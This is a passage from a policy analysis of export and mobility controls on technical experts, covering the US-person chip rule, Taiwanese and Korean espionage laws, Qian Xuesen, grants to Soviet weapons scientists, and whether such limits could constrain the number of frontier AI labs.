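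The bureau added much of this detail later. It published guidance at the end of October 2022 and amended the rule a year later to "refine and better focus" it, an official told Export Compliance Daily. The rule now exempts individuals who work for companies based in the United States or in listed partner countries, which include the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, unless a Chinese entity owns most of the company. The rule also now covers Macau and other places under a US arms embargo. The bureau amended it again in 2024 and January 2025.

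The government normally refuses licences for Chinese companies, but it considers an application case by case if the company could use an uncontrolled product that does the same job. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, and the civil penalty is more than $370,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Prosecutors have five years to bring a case. The Siasat Daily's *US senators target China tech loopholes* describes a bill that would give them ten, because smuggling operations often take longer than five years to uncover.

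### What companies and their American staff did

The largest equipment makers reacted within days. Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research withdrew employees from China's top memory chipmaker, Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), according to BNN Bloomberg (2022). ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, told its US staff to stop serving all Chinese customers while it worked out which factories the rule covered. Whalen reports in *Western suppliers cut ties with Chinese chipmakers as U.S. curbs bite* that the freeze included foreigners living in the United States. Lawyers told her that companies often suspend business broadly after a new restriction and resume some of it later.

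The Chinese equipment maker Naura told its American staff to stop developing machines and components, according to TelecomLead's *China's YMTC asks US employees to leave due to chip export restrictions*. YMTC asked Americans in core technical jobs to leave, though it was unclear how many would have to go, according to Reuters' *China's YMTC asks core U.S. employees to leave* (2022), which cited a Financial Times article. YMTC's chief executive, Simon Yang, who holds a US passport, had already stepped down to become deputy chair. TechSpot's *Chinese chipmaker YMTC is asking American employees to leave the company* reports a suspicion that he did so because of the expected sanctions.

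The best count covers people exposed to the rule, not people who left. The Wall Street Journal found at least 43 American citizens in senior posts at 16 listed Chinese chip companies by searching company filings and websites, according to Geek News Central's *American Executives Working in China Affected by U.S. Chip Restrictions* (2022). Gordon (2022) wrote that the rule could affect hundreds of Chinese-American executives. Asia Times cited Chinese media reports of many resignations but gave no total.

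One executive told reporters that the choice was to "give up your citizenship or quit your job". Gerald Yin, who founded the equipment maker AMEC in Shanghai in 2004, eventually gave up his US citizenship. He was born in China and spent 20 years in Silicon Valley. According to The Asia Business Daily's *What about US export controls*, he was one of several US citizens among AMEC's senior executives and key researchers. Yicai Global found that AMEC's annual report for 2022 still listed him as American, the 2023 report gave no nationality, and the 2024 report listed him as Chinese. AMEC did not explain the change. Yin, who is 82, remains chairman, and Caixin's *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai* (2026) reports that he planned to sell some shares to pay taxes connected with the change.

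Martijn Rasser of the Center for a New American Security told Whalen that the rule would lead to "a degradation over time" of China's abilities. Chinese chipmaking did not visibly decline. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. SMIC might have advanced faster with more foreign help, but the United States restricted machines, parts and people at the same time, so nobody can isolate the effect of the limits on people.

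### Taiwan's limits on secrets, travel and recruiters

Taiwan has more to lose from departing engineers than any other place, because TSMC makes most of the world's advanced processors there. In May 2022 its legislature amended the National Security Act to create an offence of economic espionage, which applies to people who obtain secrets about "national core key technologies" for China or another foreign power. The offence carries five to 12 years in prison and a fine of up to NT$100 million (about $3 million). The government's first list of these technologies, published in December 2023, included processes for making chips at 14 nanometres or below.

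The second change requires people whose work on core technologies receives a set level of government funding to get approval before visiting China, both while they hold the job and for three years after they leave. Anyone who goes without approval can be fined up to NT$10 million. Engineers whose work was privately funded do not need approval, so many TSMC staff can probably still accept a job in Shanghai if their contracts allow it and they take no secrets.

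Taiwan restricts the companies that recruit its chip engineers. In 2021 the labour ministry told recruitment companies to stop advertising jobs in China, especially in the chip industry. Mainland companies need permission to operate in Taiwan, and amendments in 2022 raised the maximum prison term for operating without it from one year to three. In March 2025 investigators announced that they had searched 34 places and questioned 90 people over suspected poaching by 11 Chinese companies. They alleged that SMIC had used a company registered in Samoa to open a disguised office in Taiwan. The authorities had investigated more than 100 such cases since the end of 2020.

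The best-known convictions concern stolen files. UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker, agreed to develop memory chips for Fujian Jinhua, a new state-backed Chinese company, and hired engineers from the Taiwanese unit of Micron, an American company. In 2020, a court convicted three UMC employees over the theft of Micron's trade secrets, but in 2022 appeal judges acquitted one and sharply reduced the others' sentences. Prosecutors brought the first charges under the new core-technology provisions in August 2025, against three people accused of taking details of TSMC's 2-nanometre process. They alleged that the theft benefited Tokyo Electron, a Japanese supplier, and asked for 14 years in prison for the main defendant.

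The American rule may help Taiwan keep its engineers from being poached, as an article reposted on the industry forum SemiWiki argues in its title, *US persons rule 'paralyzes' China but will help Taiwan curb poaching*. However, it can help only with Taiwanese engineers who also hold US citizenship or a green card.

### South Korea and the Samsung manager who joined CXMT

South Korea's Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology, in force since 2007, lets the government designate "national core technologies". Companies need approval to export those developed with state research money and must notify the government before exporting others. Leaking one abroad carries at least three years in prison. In July 2025 the maximum fine rose from 1.5 billion to 6.5 billion won (about $4.7 million), and prosecutors now have to prove only that the accused knew the technology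 would be used abroad, not that they intended it. A separate law from 2022 lets companies in strategic industries agree with designated experts that the experts will not join a foreign competitor for a set time.

Enforcement of such laws can be slow. A former Samsung manager, whom the courts identify only as Kim, joined the Chinese company ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) in 2016, the year it was founded. Prosecutors charged him at the start of 2024 with leaking Samsung's process for 18-nanometre memory chips, and alleged that he had also recruited about 20 other engineers. In February 2025 a Seoul trial court sentenced him to seven years in prison.

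By then CXMT was the largest Chinese maker of this type of memory, and a prison sentence could not undo what its staff had learned. The threat of prison might still deter other managers from doing the same. It probably deters most strongly those who intend to return to South Korea or have family there.

### Liang Mong-song at TSMC, Samsung and SMIC

The limits of these laws are clear in the career of Liang Mong-song, who has worked for three of the main rivals in advanced chipmaking. He earned his doctorate at Berkeley under Chenming Hu, who co-invented the FinFET, a transistor with a raised channel that became standard in advanced processors.

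| Employer | Documented | What he is reputed to have done |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, 1992–2009 | Senior research director, named on many patents | Helped win TSMC's technical lead over several generations |
| Samsung, from July 2011 | Samsung announced mass production of 14-nanometre FinFET chips in February 2015, shortly before TSMC's comparable process reached volume | Gave Samsung the know-how to overtake TSMC |
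| SMIC, from October 2017 | Co-chief executive; SMIC began volume production at 14 nanometres in 2019 and was selling 7-nanometre chips by 2022 | Took SMIC from 28 to 7 nanometres in about three years |

Liang left TSMC in February 2009 under an agreement not to work for a competitor for two years. He taught at a South Korean university with close ties to Samsung, then joined Samsung in July 2011, after the two years had ended. TSMC sued in Taiwan later that year. It argued that he had passed on its secrets, and gave the court an expert comparison that found Samsung's chips had become more like TSMC's.

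In 2014 an appeal court barred Liang from disclosing TSMC's secrets and from working for Samsung until the end of 2015, although his non-compete had expired more than three years earlier. Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld the ruling in August 2015, when about four months of the ban remained and Samsung was already selling its 14-nanometre chips. The order named Samsung and had an end date, so it did not prevent him from joining SMIC two years later.

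The claims about Liang's influence are plausible, but his effect is hard to separate from everything else that changed. Samsung spent billions of dollars on the same process and had research partners in the United States. The account of SMIC's rapid progress comes partly from Liang's resignation letter, which leaked in December 2020 after the board appointed a former TSMC colleague, Chiang Shang-yi, as vice-chairman. Liang, who ended up staying at SMIC, wrote that he and a team of more than 2,000 engineers had completed the work. His letter supports the view that a leader can save a company years of mistakes, but it also shows that the work needed many other people.

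All three of his employers were established chipmakers when he joined. His moves changed which companies were near the frontier of chipmaking, and perhaps when they got there, but not how many chipmakers existed.

### What made the chip rules enforceable

The US-person rule worked quickly because the government hardly had to look for individual engineers. Advanced factories need machines that only a handful of companies make, and those machines need regular service and spare parts. These companies had lawyers who already dealt with export licences, and they withdrew their staff. The case of Fujian Jinhua shows how much power this dependence on suppliers gives a government. In 2018, two years before Taiwan's courts convicted the UMC employees, the United States restricted sales to the company. Its American suppliers left, and its plans for mass production stalled.

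The factories are also easy to identify, because an advanced one costs billions of dollars, takes years to build and cannot be moved. A company unsure about a particular factory can ask the bureau for an advisory opinion. Senior staff at listed companies are named in public filings, which is how the Wall Street Journal found its 43 Americans. The bureau already required licences from US persons who helped foreign weapons programmes or military intelligence services, so it did not need a new licensing system.

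Frontier AI has some of these features. It has few employers, and they train their models in large data centres on chips from a few suppliers. But researchers can work far from the data centre. An American in Lisbon could help a Beijing lab fix a failing training run over a video call, without delivering or servicing anything. A state could therefore detect an employee who had joined a foreign lab much more easily than an adviser who kept another job. Much AI research is also published, and the chip rule exempts published information.

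Citizenship would limit the effect even more, because a degree or a past job in America does not make someone a US person. Jiang Daxin, who runs the Chinese developer StepFun, studied in Buffalo and spent 16 years at Microsoft. Kai-Fu Lee, who heads another Chinese developer, 01.AI, gave up his US citizenship in 2011, according to The Washington Times (2025). Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* points out that the United States cannot simply write a "foreign persons" rule to fill the gap. It instead controls foreigners through the American technology in the products they use.

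An AI version of the rule would probably affect people inside the United States first. ByteDance employs AI researchers in California, who count as US persons while they are there, regardless of citizenship. If a rule stopped them from working on ByteDance's models, some would join American labs and others would move to China or Singapore. A Chinese citizen who moved could continue the same work, but an American could not. ByteDance would lose some staff but remain a frontier lab.

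### Proposals to extend the rule to AI

In a May 2025 policy statement, the US Bureau of Industry and Security listed activities that could require a licence, including any "contract, service, or employment" that a US person knows may assist the training of AI models for companies based in China. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule* that the licence requirement applies when the person knows the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, so an American who joined the Chinese company Moonshot to improve its chatbot would not need a licence on that ground alone.

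The bureau might be able to go further without Congress. The regulation lets it notify US persons, individually or as a group, that an activity "could involve" support for those military uses and therefore needs a licence. It used this power for the 2022 chip rule and could try the same argument for large training runs. A court might ask for better evidence of a military link if the model mostly wrote software and answered customers' questions.

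Senator Josh Hawley proposed a much broader ban in January 2025. His bill would "prohibit United States persons from advancing artificial intelligence capabilities" within China (U.S. Congress, 2025). It would bar researchers and universities from knowingly working on AI with Chinese "entities of concern" or sending them related research (PolicyRisk, *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*). It would also ban imports of AI developed in China, which would create problems for American start-ups that build on Qwen and Kimi. Gupta and Reddie (2025) argue in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* that the bill could damage American technical dominance instead of protecting it. The bill had not advanced past its introduction by the end of August 2026, and it will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027.

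In August 2026 Senators Ron Wyden and John Cornyn, with four other lawmakers, made a narrower proposal, asking the Commerce Department to stop Americans from working for Chinese and Russian civilian intelligence agencies. Existing law covers military intelligence, and the department has not finished the rules for a 2022 measure meant to strengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers urge Trump to ban Americans from aiding Chinese security agencies* (2026). The senators wrote that civilian agencies can still hire consultants in the United States and buy American AI technology. The change would restrict some security contractors but few people who train models for a commercial lab.

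The newest rule restricts computing power instead. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China. The threshold equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the bureau's measure of chip performance. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the duties fall on those who supply or hold the hardware, such as data-centre operators. The same rule formally removed model weights from the list of controlled technology, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

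Congress is concentrating on hardware too. The bills that lawmakers hoped to attach to the annual defence act in late 2026 dealt with chip sales and remote access to chips (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If lawmakers later wanted to restrict people as well, they could use the new threshold to define the work, for example by requiring any American who helps a Chinese company with a training run above a certain size to get a licence. The restriction would then cover work for a large data centre, as the 2022 rule covers work for a chip factory, although the American could be advising the data centre from another country.

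## Qian Xuesen and the Soviet weapons scientists

Today's rules on AI researchers are mostly too new for their long-term effects to be known. Two older cases, in rocketry and weapons research, have known outcomes. For five years in the 1950s, the United States stopped Qian Xuesen, a leading rocket scientist, from leaving the country, and then let him go to China. In the 1990s, Western donors paid tens of thousands of former Soviet scientists, partly to keep them from selling their skills to states such as Iran and North Korea.

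### How Qian lost his clearance

Qian grew up in China and moved to the United States for graduate study in 1935. According to Caltech Archives' *Qian (Xuesen) Papers, 1946-1954*, he arrived at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in 1936 and earned a doctorate in aeronautics in 1939. He also joined a group of rocket enthusiasts nicknamed the Suicide Squad, whose research won the military funding that created the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. According to the Linda Hall Library, he travelled to Germany in 1945 to interview rocket engineers, including Wernher von Braun. By 1949 he was a full professor at Caltech and had decided to seek US citizenship.

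In 1950 the government revoked Qian's security clearance because of alleged Communist associations. Caltech's president, Lee DuBridge, and most of Qian's colleagues defended him, according to Caltech Library's *Death of JPL co founder*. Without a clearance Qian could no longer do secret military research, and he made plans to travel to China. The interview *Lee Alvin DuBridge (Part II)* (1982) covers Qian's "request to visit his parents in China", so he may not have meant at first to leave for good.

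At talks in Geneva on 8 August 1955, the Chinese diplomat Wang Bingnan said that US agents had seized Qian's baggage in August 1950, claiming that it contained classified material, and ordered him not to leave, according to his American counterpart's report to Washington (Johnson, in *Telegram 354 from Geneva*). Wang said the Immigration Service arrested Qian on 7 September and held him until he posted $15,000 bail on 23 September. He added that a Caltech dean later said the baggage held only Qian's own research and published books.

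Wang was arguing his government's case, and he dated Qian's doctorate a year too early. But Johnson did not dispute the sequence of events. He called most of it "past history" and left open whether Qian had tried to take classified documents.

### Five years under a bar on leaving

For the next five years Qian taught at Caltech but could not travel outside his home county. Wang cited a March 1953 New York Times report that one government order required Qian's deportation to China while another forbade him to leave.

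Foreigners could normally leave the United States without permission. Johnson told Wang that someone who wanted to leave "simply buys boat tickets and leaves". But in June 1951, during the Korean War, the government issued rules that let it stop certain foreign nationals from leaving. More than 400 Chinese students applied to leave over the next few years. Officials let more than 300 go and refused 120 on security grounds. Wang claimed that others never applied because they feared interrogation by the FBI, so the number of refusals may understate how many people the rules kept in the country.

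By April 1955 the government had lifted orders against 76 students. Qian wrote to a senior Chinese official that June to ask for help, and Johnson said at the August meeting that Qian could leave too. The Linda Hall Library describes his release as an exchange for 11 American prisoners from the Korean War era. Johnson mentioned no such bargain in his telegram, although China had freed 11 airmen about a week earlier, just as the talks began. Qian sailed for China in September.

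The United States had ordered Qian's deportation, but he had also been asking to leave, so the common claim that he was deported is partly right. Caltech Library emphasises that the final decision was his.

### How much China's missile programme depended on him

In 1956 Qian became the first director of the Fifth Academy of China's defence ministry, the new organisation that developed the country's missiles. Many of the first recruits were recent graduates who knew little about rockets, and Qian taught them the basics. He had already helped to build one rocket laboratory from nothing, which gave him tacit knowledge that seized papers would not have contained.

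Qian was one of many Chinese scientists with foreign training. Ren Xinmin, Tu Shou'e, Liang Shoupan and Huang Weilu, who led much of the early missile design, had studied in the United States or Britain and returned by 1949, before the American exit rules existed. In 1999 China honoured 23 scientists for their work on its nuclear weapons, missiles and satellites. All but two had studied or worked abroad, in several countries. If Qian had stayed in California, China would have lost its most experienced rocket scientist but kept most of this group.

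Soviet help mattered at least as much in the first years, because Qian could explain the theory of a rocket engine but could not have supplied a working missile or the plans for a factory. Under an agreement of October 1957, the Soviet Union supplied R-2 missiles, which had a range of nearly 600 kilometres, along with drawings and instructors. Chinese engineers learned to make the missile by copying it, and launched their first copy in November 1960, about three months after the Soviet advisers left.

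Chinese engineers found it harder to design a missile of their own. Their first attempt, the DF-2, crashed in March 1962 and flew successfully only in June 1964. Two years later China launched a version with a nuclear warhead. This period probably best shows what Qian and the other returnees contributed, because the Soviet Union was no longer helping.

China's nuclear bomb programme succeeded without Qian Xuesen as its leader. It had similar political support to the missile programme, as well as early Soviet help and its own returnees, including the physicist Qian Sanqiang, who had trained in France. China tested its first bomb in October 1964, less than four months after the DF-2 missile's first successful flight. China would therefore probably have built missiles without Qian Xuesen, but more slowly and with more mistakes.

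The five-year bar gained the United States little. In 1950 China had no missile programme for Qian to join, and it was about to enter the Korean War. The Soviet missiles would not arrive for another seven years. His knowledge of secret American work became dated while he waited, but he remained a skilled theorist and organiser. The government's first decision, to revoke his clearance, probably harmed the United States more, because it pushed a man who wanted to become an American towards a country that would let him work.

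### Exit limits in the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union restricted exit much more broadly. Citizens needed permission to leave, and officials could refuse anyone who had known state secrets. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2011) reports that scientists rarely travelled abroad and that international conferences were a privilege for the elite. Scientists could order copies of Western articles through Moscow, but these arrived late and often with parts removed by censors.

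In August 1972 the Soviet government also began charging emigrants for their higher education. The bill could equal several years' pay, and it fell mainly on Jews who wanted to move to Israel. It was a fee for leaving, comparable to the US H-1B fee for entry. The charge caused protests abroad, and members of the US Congress threatened to withhold trade benefits. Officials stopped collecting it within about a year but continued to refuse many people permission to leave.

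The Soviet Union built a very large scientific workforce despite these limits. In 1988 it and Eastern Europe had 26.6 per cent of the world's scientists and engineers, slightly more than North America, according to figures that Ganguli cites. But the state had to keep enforcing the limits to retain its scientists, who had seen little of how their colleagues elsewhere worked.

A Soviet law of May 1991 gave citizens a general right to leave, but it took full effect only in 1993, after the Soviet Union had broken up. Russia could still keep people who had known important secrets in the country for five years or more. Many weapons scientists were therefore never as free to leave as other researchers.

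### Where the scientists went after 1991

State funding for Russian science fell by 75 per cent between 1991 and 1994. Ganguli calculates that the average Russian wage in 1993 was about $26 a month, and some scientists she interviewed had earned as little as $7. Western governments feared that people who could build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons would sell their knowledge to whoever paid.

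Most of those who left their laboratories stayed in Russia. *Post-Cold War Diaspora of Russian Particle Physicists* (2025) estimates that about half of Russia's researchers left science during the 1990s and 2000s, while about 5 per cent, or 15,000 to 20,000 people, emigrated for good. More than 40 per cent of the emigrants went to Europe and about 30 per cent to the United States. In a FREE Policy Brief (2014), Ganguli traced arrivals in the United States through the addresses on scientific papers and found that they rose sharply in the early 1990s and continued for several years.

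Weapons scientists seem to have followed a similar pattern. In *Swords into Market Shares*, Schweitzer (2000) wrote that tens of thousands had left their laboratories to work as traders and handymen, but few had sold their secrets. Secret sales would be hard to detect, so more of them may have done so than is known.

Even a few scientists selling what they knew could have done serious harm. The National Academies warned in the 1990s that "one or two 'Klaus Fuchs's'" would be enough, referring to the physicist who gave the Soviet Union details of the first American atomic bombs. Scientists could also share their knowledge without emigrating, which exit controls would not have prevented. Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe a shift from emigration to training foreign specialists inside the former Soviet states. In July 1998, for example, Russia closed a programme for Iranian students at a technical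 university in St Petersburg on national security grounds.

### Paying weapons scientists to do civilian research

The main international response was the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow. The European Union, Japan, Russia and the United States agreed to create it in 1992, and it began work in March 1994, according to NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*. Weapons scientists proposed civilian research projects, donor governments chose which to fund, and the centre managed the money and checked the work. Participants could earn a living in their own field without moving abroad.

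According to the ISTC, by December 2017 the centre had funded over 4,200 proposals worth more than $1.2 billion and had given grants to over 76,000 scientists. The grants came to $569.4 million, or about $7,500 per scientist over the life of the programme. At 1993 wages, that would have been about 24 years' pay. Russian wages later rose a great deal, so the grants were worth much less to scientists who joined late.

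The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) notes that the centre's officials accepted that grants did not necessarily support scientists full-time. A participant might therefore have spent part of the week on a civilian project and the rest on ordinary work at a weapons institute. This was a problem for anyone who wanted Russia to do less weapons research. It mattered less if the aim was to keep experts from going to other states, since a scientist with two incomes in Russia had less reason to seek work in a country such as Iran.

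Russia eventually withdrew from the centre, which had brought about $1 billion from the United States and other donors into former weapons laboratories (The Moscow Times, 2011). The centre later moved to Kazakhstan. A programme that pays scientists inside another country needs that country's consent, so the donors had to accept Russia's decision.

### What Russian scientists said they would do

*Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) provides the best-known evidence on whether such payments worked. Deborah Ball, a security analyst at a US weapons laboratory, and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist, surveyed 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists in 2002 and 2003. Half had received Western grants, 12 per cent had applied without success and 38 per cent had never applied.

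About a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. The published summaries do not give a separate figure for each country. According to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*, which reports a 2004 lecture by Ball, 12 per cent of those with a Western grant were willing to go, compared with 25 per cent of the others. Older scientists, women and people living in or near Moscow were less willing. Past work on weapons made no difference.

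Those percentages are not quite consistent. If half the sample had a rate of 12 per cent and half a rate of 25, the overall rate would be 18.5 per cent, but the lecture summary gives 21. The two group rates may be adjusted for age, location and other differences, which would explain the gap.

In a conference version of *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*, scientists with Russian grants were no less willing to go than those without. This makes it less likely that Western grantees were loyal simply because they were better researchers, since Russian grants presumably also went to good researchers. Foreign grants may have paid more, or brought contact with Western colleagues that scientists did not want to lose. Donors may also have chosen applicants who already preferred to work with the West.

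The survey has two larger weaknesses. First, Russia's atomic energy ministry refused access to its institutes, so the sample excludes the people who designed nuclear weapons. Second, the survey measured willingness to consider a job, which is far from taking one. Most respondents who said yes probably never received an offer, and some who said no might have accepted a good one. The US State Department's programme for the centre also paid for the survey, so the sponsor had an interest in the result, although Ball and Gerber found awkwardly high willingness among grantees too.

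If 10,000 scientists had dangerous knowledge and grants cut the share willing to leave from 25 to 12 per cent, the number willing to leave would fall from 2,500 to 1,200. A weapons programme that wanted a dozen recruits would still have plenty of people to approach. Grants could therefore reduce the outflow without preventing a hostile state from assembling a team.

### The $500 emergency grants

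A private programme gives better evidence of what people did, rather than what they said. In December 1992 the financier George Soros promised $100 million over two years for scientists in the former Soviet Union. His foundation's first scheme gave $500, about a year's salary, to each applicant who had published at least three papers in recognised journals since 1988, a simple test chosen for speed. More than 26,000 scientists received the money.

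Ganguli used that test to compare nearly identical people. In her example, two physicists in Moscow each published two papers in 1992. One had published an earlier paper in 1988 and qualified, while the other had published hers in 1987 and did not. If those who qualified later differed from those who did not, the grant was the most likely reason.

Not everyone who qualified applied, and her records matched names imperfectly. Scientists just above the cut-off were only about 15 percentage points more likely to have received a grant than those just below it. To estimate the effect of a grant, she therefore scaled up the difference between the groups:

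effect of a grant = difference in outcome at the cut-off ÷ difference in the share who received a grant

Between 1994 and 1997, scientists just above the cut-off published about 0.4 more papers than those just below. Dividing 0.4 by 0.15 gives about 2.7 extra papers per grant. With further adjustments, Ganguli estimated 1.9 extra papers per grant. Scientists just below the cut-off published an average of 1.7 papers.

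The grants also kept people in research. About half of the scientists just below the cut-off were still publishing between 1998 and 2002, and a grant raised that share by an estimated 40 percentage points. This is a surprisingly large effect for a single payment of $500. The true effect could be considerably smaller, because the estimate is scaled up from a difference of only about six points between scientists just above and just below the cut-off. The published article, *Saving Soviet Science* (2017), still found that the grants significantly increased the number who remained in science.

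The effect on emigration was weaker, and the 2011 draft found no significant change across the whole sample. In Moscow, where it was easier to get visas and flights, a grant lowered emigration by 32 percentage points among those who stayed in science. A simpler comparison of people within a year of the cut-off did not confirm that result. Outside Moscow, the grant mainly kept people from leaving research for other jobs.

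The best scientists may have responded differently. About 2,000 of them received another $1,000 to share with their research teams, and this money seems to have made it easier for the team leaders to emigrate. Ganguli suggests that it kept them productive long enough to find posts abroad. This is discouraging for a government that wants to keep potential founders, who are more likely to resemble those leaders than a scientist who had published only three papers in about five years.

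### Comparing a bar, expulsion and payment

| Policy | Cost to whoever adopted it | Reach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bar on leaving, 1950–1955 | Little money; lost Qian's goodwill | Qian and at least 120 students | Delayed Qian by five years |
| Soviet exit limits, until 1991 | Enforcement, and isolation from foreign science | Nearly all citizens | Kept most scientists until the limits ended |
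| Letting or making Qian go, 1955 | Little money; lost a founder of a rocket laboratory | One leading scientist | China gained the first head of its missile academy |
| ISTC grants, from 1994 | Over $1.2bn in funded proposals by 2017 | Over 76,000 scientists | Few known sales of secrets; the centre's share of the credit is unknown |
| Soros's individual grants, 1993 | About $13m | Over 26,000 scientists | More stayed in science; little clear effect on emigration |

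Barring a scientist from leaving costs little and can stop a named person immediately, which payment cannot guarantee. But a bar works only while the state keeps it in place, and it can make the person want to leave even more. The United States did the worst thing for its own purposes with Qian. It barred him from leaving and kept him out of secret work for five years, so it gained little from his presence, and then it expelled him to the country it was worried about.

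Payment costs more but gives people a reason to stay even after the programme is no longer involved with them. It also reached many scientists whom officials would not have thought to list. Its success in Russia is hard to separate from other causes, such as the remaining travel limits on people who had known secrets. Many scientists also felt responsible for how others used their work, and a majority of those Ball and Gerber surveyed approved of controls on weapons researchers who wanted to work abroad. A scheme that relied on money alone might have done worse.

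### How far the comparison applies to AI

A weapons scientist could rarely found a programme alone. Missiles need factories and test ranges, and nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, so almost every possible employer was a government. There were therefore few dangerous destinations, and Western donors could concentrate on a few states. AI researchers also need expensive equipment, but they can rent computing power and raise money from private investors in dozens of friendly countries.

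The aims also differ. The donors in the 1990s did not much mind if a missile engineer took a job in Munich or sold cars in Moscow, because neither job would help Iran get a missile. A policy meant to limit the number of frontier labs would have to cover moves to places like Munich too, since a team there could start a new lab as easily as a team in a rival state.

Pay is an even larger obstacle. Soros could offer each scientist a year's salary for a total of about $13 million, slightly less than the single pay package that Tencent was rumoured to have offered Yao Shunyu. A year's pay for 26,000 AI researchers at, say, $500,000 each would cost $13 billion, a thousand times as much. Russian scientists also had little chance of another income in their own field, so the ISTC mostly had to pay them enough to escape poverty. An AI researcher thinking of leaving a frontier lab usually has several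 offers already, so a government would have to outbid other labs and investors.

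## Whether people, computing power or money limit the number of labs

A rule that stops researchers from moving reduces the number of labs only if founding teams are scarcer than the other things a lab needs, chiefly computing power and money. If ten teams want to start labs and investors will fund only three, a visa rule that blocks five teams still leaves five, which is enough for all three labs.

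### A simple model of entry

The number of labs changes from one year to the next as follows:

labs next year = labs this year + entries − closures − mergers

Entries depend on how many founding teams exist and how many of them get past three obstacles:

entries = founding teams × share free to move × share funded × share that obtains enough computing power

An entry here is a company with the means to train a frontier model, whether or not it succeeds, so Safe Superintelligence would count.

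The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the world has 12 labs and 40 teams that could each found another. Half of the teams are free to move, investors would fund 80 per cent of those, and half of the funded teams can get enough chips. Then 8 new labs open (40 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5). If one lab closes and another disappears in a merger, the total rises from 12 to 18.

If new visa and exit rules halve the share of teams that are free to move, only four labs open. The same number open if mobility recovers but access to chips halves. Halving any factor in this formula halves the number of labs that open, so the formula alone can't show that one input is scarcer than another.

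A fixed limit on one input changes that. If investors have enough money for only three new labs a year, the number of new labs is three or the result of the formula, whichever is smaller.

| Invented scenario | Free to move | Obtain enough chips | Entries without a funding cap | Entries with a cap of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 50% | 8 | 3 |
| Mobility halved | 25% | 50% | 4 | 3 |
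| Access to chips halved | 50% | 25% | 4 | 3 |
| Both halved | 25% | 25% | 2 | 2 |

With the cap, halving mobility alone doesn't change the number of entries, because four teams still compete for three places. In general, halving mobility has no effect if the cap is at most half the number of entries that the formula gives. But if access to chips has already halved, halving mobility cuts entries from three to two. Access to chips can therefore determine whether a visa rule affects the number of labs.

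An immigration restriction may change the labs even when it doesn't change how many there are. If investors back three teams and have only four to choose from instead of eight, they will probably back a weaker one, and that lab may take longer to catch up. The restriction may also change which countries the three labs are in.

The share of teams that are free to move can fall faster than the share of people who are. Suppose a team has five essential members, each with an 87 per cent chance of being free to leave. All five are free in about half of such teams, because 0.87 to the fifth power is about 0.5. If a new rule lowers each person's chance by about an eighth, to 76 per cent, all five are free in only about a quarter of teams, half as many as before. Real teams can often replace a missing member, so this is close to the worst case.

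### What labs spend on people and chips

Labs' budgets give a first indication of what is scarce. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier and colleagues (2024) estimated the cost of developing several frontier models, including experiments and the final training run. Research staff accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of the cost including their equity, and 19 to 33 per cent excluding it. Chips and other hardware made up most of the rest, and energy only a few per cent.

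Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, later broke down the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The figures cover each company's total spending, so they also include the cost of computing power used to serve customers.

| Company and period | Staff | Computing power for research | Computing power for customers | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
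| Anthropic, 2025 | 30%, including other costs | 42% | 28% | Included under staff |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | 15% | 45% | 12% | 27% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | 23% | 59% | 3% | 15% |

The figures for Anthropic are based on press reports of its accounts, and Epoch AI considers them somewhat speculative. Anthropic published better figures in October and November 2026, when it filed to go public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of the year, and estimates that at least $5.93 billion of that went to training, research and internal use. Personnel cost about $3.1 billion over the same six months, based on the totals in TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*.

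Staff therefore made up about 34 per cent of the combined $9 billion. But about $2.2 billion of the personnel cost was stock, and without it the share falls to 13 per cent. That is well below the 19 to 33 per cent that Cottier and colleagues found, even though Anthropic's payroll includes salespeople and lawyers as well as researchers. In cash terms, computing power has become a larger part of the cost of building a frontier model.

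The share that includes stock is less certain. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* explains that, by the end of June, Anthropic had recorded no expense for one large class of employee stock because those awards depended on the public sale. If the sale had happened on 30 June, Anthropic would have recorded $2.9 billion at once, and staff would have made up about half of the total. Some of the $2.9 billion probably rewarded work from earlier years.

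An input can be a small share of a new lab's budget and still be the hardest to obtain. A developer can get more chips by signing another contract, but it can't buy a team that has already trained a frontier model. High pay is a better sign of scarcity than a large share of costs, and Epoch AI notes that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek. But richer labs can afford to pay more, so the gap doesn't prove that researchers are scarcer than chips.

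### What researchers said held them back

In a CSET survey of more than 400 AI researchers, more respondents named talent than computing power as an important factor in the success of their projects. *Resource Democratization*, a later paper by Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues on the same survey, also found that researchers in the United States worried more about talent and data than about access to computing power.

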